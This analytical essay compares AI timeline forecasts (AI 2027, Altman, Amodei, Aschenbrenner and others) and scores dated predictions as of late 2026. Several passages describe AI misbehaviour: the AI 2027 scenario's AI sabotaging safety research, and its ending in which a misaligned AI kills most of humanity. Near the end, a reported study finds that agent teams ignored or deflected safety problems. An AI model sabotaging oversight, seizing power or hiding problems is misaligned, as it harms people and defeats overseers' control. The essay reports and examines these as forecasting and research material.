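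The authors don't run an AI company, but they have some ties to the industry. Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, also helps manage a venture fund that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, volunteered to rewrite the scenario in a livelier style.

### Defining the capability and deriving a date

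Altman gives no test for superintelligence, and some of Amodei's six properties of powerful AI are matters of judgment. The scenario depends on a narrower milestone, the "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define numerically in *Timelines Forecast*. Using 5% of its computing power, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Outsiders would need the company's internal figures to check this, but they would know which figures to request.

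Lifland and Jurkovic estimate the milestone's date starting from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given reliability. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every four and a half months.

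Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years, because he thinks real work is much harder than METR's tidy tasks. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. The dates in the table are a simplified calculation from these numbers, not the output of their model, and don't account for cost or for AI speeding up research.

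| Horizon needed | Date if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Any length at all | No date | December 2028 |

Most of the case for 2027 therefore comes from assuming that progress speeds up. A reader who rejects that assumption can see how much later the date becomes.

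Their second method starts from a forecast of when AI will reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tests. They then add time for each thing that makes the real job harder. For example, Lifland adds three months for handling large codebases and six for working without ready-made feedback. Most of these additions are guesses, but each is made separately, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

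Neither Altman nor Amodei published anything similar. In January 2026 Amodei again wrote that the arrival date "deserves an essay of its own", but this time he briefly gave some reasons.

### How much will AI speed up AI research?

Altman imagines doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be a tenfold or 120-fold speed-up. He doesn't say which he expects, or when.

In his footnote on AI that helps to create better AI, Amodei writes that "its effect will be smaller than you might imagine". He means the effect on the rest of science. He expects AI to "continue to get smarter quickly", but thinks that experiments, data and other limits will keep science from speeding up by as much. He gives no number, so nobody can tell how large an effect would prove him wrong.

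Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) do give numbers in *Takeoff Forecast*. For each milestone, they estimate how much faster AI software would improve with AI's help than without it, and how long people working without AI, with a fixed supply of computers, would need to reach the next milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
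|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| AI as good as the best AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| AI vastly better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

The three waits add up to 118 years of human research. If the speed-up rises by a steady percentage between milestones, AI completes all of it in about ten months, close to the authors' median of about a year. Altman's tenfold speed-up falls between the first two milestones and his 120-fold speed-up between the second and third. If he means the same kind of research, the scenario reaches both of his figures within eight months after the superhuman coder.

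Kokotajlo and Lifland give the most reasoning for the fivefold figure. They assume a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next. This is Amodei's idea of returns to intelligence applied to AI research. He could accept the fivefold figure without accepting the later ones. The 25-fold figure relies largely on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

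The published numbers show that the later estimates are little more than guesses. For the last step, the authors' 80% range for people working alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Replacing 95 years with a million in the same calculation lengthens that step from two months to about 1,700 years. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

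### Linking events and stating probabilities

Altman puts AI agents, new insights and robots in successive years without explaining why one should take a year to follow another. In AI 2027, each event helps cause the next. Better coding makes the American model worth stealing, the theft narrows the American lead, and the narrow lead makes OpenBrain reluctant to slow down for safety. A critic can object to any of these links, for example by arguing that OpenBrain would guard its model better.

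The authors also stated how likely they thought their main milestone was. Their overall forecasts in April 2025 gave these dates for a superhuman coder:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch, three outside forecasters | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians are later than the year in the scenario's title. Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI's abilities had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. The authors kept 2027 partly because he still thought it was the most likely single year and partly because, according to Astral Codex Ten, "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

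The most likely year for an event can still have a low probability. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen then. A title is too short to explain this. Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the median.

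The company heads seldom give probabilities for their dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability Anthropic attaches to its prediction, since a phrase like "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Amodei's "as early as 2026" could mean 5% or 40%.

### Describing failure

The scenario has two full endings, one of them a catastrophe. The story splits when a committee of officials and company staff must decide how to respond to signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research.

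In the ending the authors thought more likely, the committee votes to carry on. The AI builds successors that share its goals, and the company and the government come to depend on them. In 2030, once robots can keep the economy running without people, the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. Even then, a small group of people may end up with most of the power.

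Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a successful outcome that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't find one in which governments behaved realistically and everyone had enough time. This account is more informative than Amodei's condition that everything goes right, because it specifies what would have to go right and why it might not. A safer path may still exist, since the team could try only the plots they thought of.

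The race ending also contains claims its authors doubted. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, because keeping them alive would take very few of its resources.

### Outside review and the danger of detail

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei thanks seven outside readers by name, along with many people at Anthropic, for reviewing drafts. He includes a counterargument from one of the seven, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in a footnote. Altman names no reviewers in "The Gentle Singularity".

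The scenario received far more review than the leaders' essays. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that hundreds of people read the text before publication, and its long list of acknowledgments includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI. The project also offered readers $100 for each error they found, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

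The authors also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out how events might unfold. They have since run over 30. Each takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people, who have included congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some games ended with governments giving up control to the leading company, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few led to a world war. These exercises can show that a reaction is plausible, but they aren't evidence that the technology will arrive in 2027, because every game begins in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built.

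Review also doesn't stop a detailed story from seeming more likely than it is. Suppose a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did. The whole plot has only an 11% chance, yet readers may find it more convincing than a vague statement because each step explains the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

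Lifland accepts that any particular detail is unlikely, and he gave the goals that the AI develops in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. But leaving out unlikely events would also mislead readers. He gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary happening. An author who always wrote down the most likely outcome would never include such an event, even though there would be a 63% chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027.

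Readers can best guard against this effect by judging the forecast separately from the story. The authors make that possible, but the forecast influenced the story less than readers might assume. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timing and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of work. The forecasts served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, says the supporting research turns a "cool story" into a contribution to debate, and that many readers missed this research.

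### The dispute over the growth curve

The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written by a computational physicist under a pseudonym. It examines the model's assumptions and its code, which is only about 300 lines long. *The practical value of flawed models* describes much of the critique as an attack on the "unjustified weirdness" of the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Its author had already set the probability of that curve to roughly zero when trying out the code.

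The assumption that every doubling takes 10% less time than the last has strange results, as the table of dates above shows. The doublings never add up to more than 45 months, however many there are, so the AI's time horizon would become infinite in December 2028. The starting point also hardly matters. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would reach Jurkovic's threshold just seven months later. With steady doublings, the delay would be more than two years.

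Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that progress probably does get easier at long horizons. Someone who can manage a 100-year project has most of the skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas a ten-day task may require skills that a one-day task doesn't. They admitted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had circulated didn't show a typical run of the model. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they maintained that even without the curve, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 10%.

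titotal is right that the curve has little evidence behind it, and it has a large effect on the date. But Lifland and Jurkovic never treated it as certain, and Lifland's overall median was later than either of his models gave. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal goes too far in places by demanding that every calculation closely match past data. No forecast of an unprecedented technology could fully meet that standard.

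### Corrections after publication

The authors have changed their forecasts several times. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models, which moved their medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December the team disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it became a superhuman coder, making the date in one of the models about nine months too early. In one example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 times at the halfway point instead of 1.87. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old models that month and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had.

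AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both men's median dates for AGI as far back as the records allow. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

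| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Changes this large in so short a time suggest that nobody should plan around one median. They also show that the authors will move their dates earlier or later in response to evidence. In April 2026, the authors moved the dates earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

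Publishing a median and later revising it can damage a forecaster's reputation, a risk that forecasters who never give a median avoid. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back a confident prediction of 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that it had never been confident of that year, and that some of the articles compared its old most likely year with its new median.

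Amodei's timeline moved later with less acknowledgment. In an October 2024 essay, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, a little over a year away. In January 2026, he cited that essay for the view that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away". Because 15 months had passed, this moved the earliest date to 2027, but he didn't present it as a revision.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also listed predictions that had missed. For example, the scenario has China merging its leading AI efforts into one by mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this.

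The same update added a new way to estimate when coding will be automated, based on how much AI already speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that automation corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 21 months. Starting instead from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey would give 13 months, while starting from the 4% gain that Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible would give 44 months.

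These forecasters therefore depend partly on what AI companies tell them. In the project's April update, they also counted the short timelines of some company researchers as weak evidence. If people at the companies are too optimistic about their own tools, some of that optimism will carry over into the independent forecast.

### Two other ways to reason about the future

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, before any of the company heads' essays covered here. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial stake in his forecast. His claims are as bold as Altman's, but he explains more of his reasoning.

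Aschenbrenner extrapolates from past growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, which he measures in powers of ten. He estimates that each contributes about half a power of ten a year, so together they make AI training about ten times more effective every year. Over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he says, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student. Another four years at this pace would bring a similar jump by 2027, to AI that could do the work of an AI researcher. He calls AGI by then "strikingly plausible" and says this requires only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

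"Situational Awareness" estimates how fast AI is improving and how much more it must improve to do a researcher's work, both of which are missing from Altman's argument. It bases the first estimate on measurements and the second on a comparison between AI models and schoolchildren. But GPT-4 knew far more law than any high-school student and failed at tasks that a child can do. Even if the measured trends continue, nobody can say that another jump of the same size would produce an AI that can do a researcher's work.

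He also answers the question about AI research, arguing that the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers could make ten years of progress in algorithms in a year or less. That is the slower of the two speeds Altman gives. Unlike Altman, he discusses the obstacles, including the shortage of computers for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so a reader who thinks he underestimates the computer shortage can dispute that part of his argument.

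In "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month as the scenario, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start instead from how earlier inventions spread. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. They expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

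This objection applies more to Altman's picture of the 2030s than to his dates for new AI systems. Even if a company built an extraordinary model in 2027, hospitals could still take 20 years to reorganise around it. The history is weaker evidence about AI research itself, because an AI company can adopt its own tools immediately, without a regulator's permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They say AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But they give no dates or probabilities, so their predictions are harder to score than the scenario's.

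In November 2025 they and three of the scenario's authors published a list of points they agreed on. One was that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if a company built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such an AI is close.

### What larger groups of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly answers questions about AI. Its first results, from November 2025, covered 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company employees. The institute also surveyed 60 people with outstanding forecasting records and about 1,400 members of the public.

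One question described three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the world with the fastest progress, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. This is close to what Amodei calls powerful AI. The experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each world best matched reality. On average, they expected 23% to choose the fastest world and 28% to choose the slowest, in which AI is a useful assistant but changes little. Amodei's company had said it expected powerful AI to arrive about four years before the end of 2030.

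The median expert also predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and that AI would use 7% of the country's electricity, which is an average of roughly 33 gigawatts for the whole industry. Altman's internal target was 250 gigawatts for OpenAI alone by 2033, though not necessarily all in the United States. The institute concluded that the experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading companies and much more than the public.

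Older surveys give later dates, and their results depend heavily on wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the probability of a milestone by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year. The AI Futures Project takes this second effect as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. It also cites a combination of forecasts from two prediction sites that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

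| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in a few thousand days |
| Prediction sites, late 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2025 | Fastest of three worlds | 23% of the panel expected to choose it at the end of 2030 |
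| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

The researchers surveyed in 2023 thus gave a 10% chance of something at least as demanding as powerful AI arriving by 2027. They and Amodei could both call that date possible, but they would disagree about whether to say "we expect" it, as Anthropic does.

Large groups have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave a median of 8.6% and the forecasters 2.3%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two widely used tests.

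Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts for that year that instead overshot. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. But someone could predict high scores and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they thought the tests left out most of what makes a worker useful. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, so even perfect forecasts of test scores wouldn't settle their disagreement.

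## How have the dated predictions fared by December 2026?

Forecasters normally agree in advance on what would make a prediction right or wrong. The company leaders rarely did this, so anyone who scores their predictions now has to write the criteria already knowing much of what happened, and bias for or against the leaders can make those criteria too lenient or too strict. The table therefore gives two readings of each prediction. The strict reading is what an ordinary reader would probably have pictured at the time, and the lenient reading is the least that would make the words true.

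| Prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | It exists by the end of 2026 | It had some chance of existing by then | Strict: no public model qualifies. Lenient: cannot fail |
| Altman, January 2025: agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Agents noticeably raise output in several industries | Agents change the output of some companies | Strict: missed. Lenient: met |
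| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | A model has all six properties in Amodei's essay | A model has the four in Anthropic's submission | Not due until early 2027 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Across the software industry | At Anthropic | Strict: missed. Lenient: met, perhaps a few months late |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 "will likely" bring systems that find novel insights | AI supplies essential ideas for a result that experts consider important | AI finds anything new and correct | Strict: met. Lenient: met before he wrote |
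| Altman, June 2025: 2027 "may" bring robots that do real-world tasks | Robots on sale do varied tasks in unfamiliar places without remote help | A robot does a useful job outside a laboratory | Strict: not due until the end of 2027. Lenient: met before he wrote |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Outsiders confirm that it reliably does research tasks lasting days | OpenAI judges that it does | Strict: unknown. Lenient: met |
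| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" by AI in 2026 | AI makes a small discovery that specialists value | AI finds anything new and correct | Both met, and far exceeded |

### Why a "may" is hard to fail

Five of the eight predictions are hedged with "may", "could", "likely" or "plausible". Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "likely" for chances of at least 66%. By that standard, Altman's prediction that 2026 "will likely" bring novel insights would score about 0.44 or worse if it failed.

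His "may" for robots has no such minimum. If he meant a 10% chance and no robots arrive in 2027, he would score 0.01, which is excellent. If he meant 60%, he would score 0.36. Whichever he meant, readers will probably credit him with a success if the robots arrive, but they can't call the prediction a failure if the robots don't.

AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* scores 18 of Amodei's predictions from 0 to 100 according to how far the world has moved towards each. The average was 18% on 30 November 2026, though the site describes the scores as judgments rather than measurements. Most of the predictions concern the years after powerful AI arrives, so a low score now doesn't mean they have failed. A high score may also reflect progress that didn't come from AI. Infectious disease has the highest score, at 31%, but the news listed under it is about measles, deaths from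 which fell to a record low while the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their measles elimination status.

### Agents at work

AI agents became real products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in February, and by the end of the year it was bringing in about $1 billion a year at its current rate. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for an agent that didn't change their output, so Altman's prediction holds on the lenient reading.

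Early measurements were less encouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is a reason to be wary of Altman's claim that some scientists are two or three times more productive.

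Amodei made a bolder prediction about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. This was wrong for the industry as a whole but roughly right for Anthropic. Google, which uses AI heavily, reported in April 2025 that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

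Anthropic gave firmer figures in its October 2026 securities filing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, since a longer program isn't necessarily better. Even so, the job of an engineer at Anthropic has clearly changed from typing code to mostly directing an AI and reviewing its work.

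US productivity figures don't show the unusually fast growth that we should see if agents had transformed most companies. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

AI could have transformed programming without clearly changing these figures. Software developers make up about 1% of American workers and earn roughly 2% of all wages. If AI halved the labour needed for everything they produce, the country would make a one-time saving of about 1% of its labour costs. National productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. To have a clear effect on national productivity, agents would also have to speed up work in hospitals, shops, factories and offices. Most readers would have expected something like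 that from agents that "join the workforce", and it hadn't happened by late 2026, let alone in 2025.

### Novel insights

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

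The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A second version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one by computer too. The result also covers a broader form of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

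Nobody disputes that the result is important. Altman's prediction also requires the AI to have had insights of its own, and Claude shares the credit for this proof with Alpöge. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Altman wrote of systems that can figure out novel insights, but he didn't say they would do it without any help. A proof in which Claude did the later and harder part therefore meets even the strict reading of his prediction.

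Some mathematicians would question the word "insight". In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A proof of 17 million lines shows that a statement is true without necessarily helping anyone see why. The much shorter second version suggests that this may be temporary, since AI can also simplify what it finds.

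AI's other mathematical results are uneven. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational solutions its equation has, from at least 29 to at least 32. But the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered 20 years earlier, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

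Altman's prediction deserves no credit on the lenient reading, because AI had already met that standard when he wrote. Less than a month before "The Gentle Singularity", Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that had found a way to multiply certain 4×4 grids of numbers in 48 steps instead of the 49 that a well-known method from 1969 takes. The method was new, correct and mildly useful.

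Altman deserves credit on the strict reading, and more than OpenAI does. In November 2025 the company expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026, which was further from the truth than his essay. The Riemann proof came from a competitor's AI, so Altman didn't make this prediction come true just by carrying out his own plans.

However, mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof within hours, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and discard the wrong ones. Amodei's medical predictions depend on experiments that cannot be checked so quickly.

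### Robots

Altman's prediction about robots has almost 13 months left. On the lenient reading, it had already come true when he made it. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In June 2024, Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, began paid work moving plastic crates in a Georgia warehouse. By November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 crates.

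Altman clearly meant something more versatile, since he goes on to imagine humanoid robots that dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories. Late in 2025 the most capable humanoids were still doing one job each. The company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours, or one part every 50 seconds. This is useful work, but conventional factory robots have done similar work for decades.

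Homes are harder for robots because every kitchen is different. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. The company offered to have an employee steer Neo remotely through its cameras for chores it hadn't learned. A robot like this would have to do those chores without the employee by the end of 2027 to meet the strict reading.

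### AI doing AI research

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026. He described this goal and the later one, a full AI researcher by March 2028, as the "core thrust" of the company's research programme. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reported on 6 September that OpenAI considered the first goal met. Altman told developers the same thing on 29 September, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026).

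OpenAI's definition of the intern includes research tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days", according to *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026). The definition gives no success rate, so it would fit a system that completed one such task in three as well as one that completed 19 in 20, although a laboratory could leave only the second to work alone. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across OpenAI's research teams. OpenAI was on time by its own judgment, but nobody outside the company has published a test that would confirm it.

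Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, examine some of its internal data. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the gain came from AI helping with the research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out that this was happening while Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down.

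METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop described in Altman's essay, in which AI speeds up AI research, has begun. It has two weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. AI also does best on well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, may not have doubled.

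Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, which may overrate themselves. But this bias would have to have grown much larger in six months to explain the whole increase.

Taken at face value, Anthropic's figures imply that coding goes 45 times as fast, while METR's imply that research as a whole goes only twice as fast. If both are right, everything other than coding must have taken about half of the original time, by Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of the work gets faster. *AI 2027* assumes, more optimistically, that coding 100 times as fast would speed up research fivefold, which is possible only if everything else takes about a fifth of the original time. The comparison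 is rough, because 45 times as much code isn't 45 times as much useful work and the two figures have different starting points. Still, it suggests that speeding up coding alone would now do little more to speed up research at Anthropic, and that further acceleration depends on AI taking over the rest of a researcher's job.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November the company wrote in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had separately said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

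In June, after Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself, Gary Marcus replied that the company had shown "just faster coding — entirely under human control", Futurism reported. Anthropic had written of such self-improvement that "we are not there yet", according to Scientific American. Marcus's claim that the progress was just in coding has since become harder to defend, because the Riemann proof and METR's estimate both go beyond coding. He is still right about human control, since people supervise the work that Claude leads.

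To Vima quoted a more aggressive forecast from Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who told an audience in London that fully self-improving AI could come "within the next two years, and possibly sooner". That two-year period ends around the middle of 2028, shortly after OpenAI's deadline for its automated researcher.

### Is there a country of geniuses yet?

Amodei's definition of powerful AI has six properties, and the best public models of late 2026 have some of them.

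| Property | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Extraordinary in mathematics and programming, with no comparable proof of ability in biology or fiction | Partly met |
| Uses every channel a remote worker has, better than the most capable people | The channels exist, but not superhuman skill in all of them | Partly met |
| Works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks | Often manages a day or more, and weeks only in favourable cases | Partly met |
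| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | AI models have run automated experiments | Met |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Fast enough at reading and writing, but no company publishes the number of copies it could run | Unknown |
| Copies work separately or collaborate as people do | Dozens or hundreds work together, with some weaknesses | Partly met |

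Amodei gives three examples of what the first property would allow: proving unsolved theorems, writing difficult software from scratch and writing extremely good novels. AI has proved unsolved theorems and writes a great deal of difficult software from scratch. There is no agreed test for an extremely good novel, and neither literary prizes nor sales would settle the question. AI falls further short of the requirement to cover "most relevant fields". Claude has found an enzyme system whose purpose nobody yet knows, and AI designs proteins that attach to their targets, but neither is the kind of finished discovery that wins a Nobel Prize in medicine.

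AI has advanced fastest on the long-task property in Amodei's definition. Amodei noted in January that METR had assessed Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as able to do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Reaching a 40-hour working week from there takes 3.3 doublings. If the length doubled every four and a half months, the rate that *AI 2027* used, AI would reach a week in February 2027. If it doubled twice as fast, in line with METR's recent finding, AI would have reached a week in July 2026. A week at 50% reliability would still fall short of Amodei's definition, because an employee is expected to finish more than half of their assignments.

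AI has worked for longer under favourable conditions. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians already had a proof on paper, and the proof-checking software, Lean, rejected every faulty step. Few managers could give an AI such precise instructions or such quick feedback.

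Whether a company could run millions of copies depends partly on electricity. In "The Gentle Singularity" Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. If such a query takes ten seconds, one copy running continuously draws about 120 watts, and a million copies draw about 120 megawatts. OpenAI and Anthropic are contracting for many times as much. A large model working on a difficult problem may well need ten times as much power as a typical query did in 2025, but even then a million copies would need only about 1.2 gigawatts. Running millions of copies is therefore probably possible, or soon will be, though this doesn't show that any company could run that many copies of its best model.

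Copies of a model do collaborate, but imperfectly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams checked for problems less than single agents did and more often ignored or deflected them, largely because responsibility was spread among them. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped. Human committees have the same weakness, so this kind of collaboration arguably meets Amodei's condition that copies work together "in the same way humans would collaborate".

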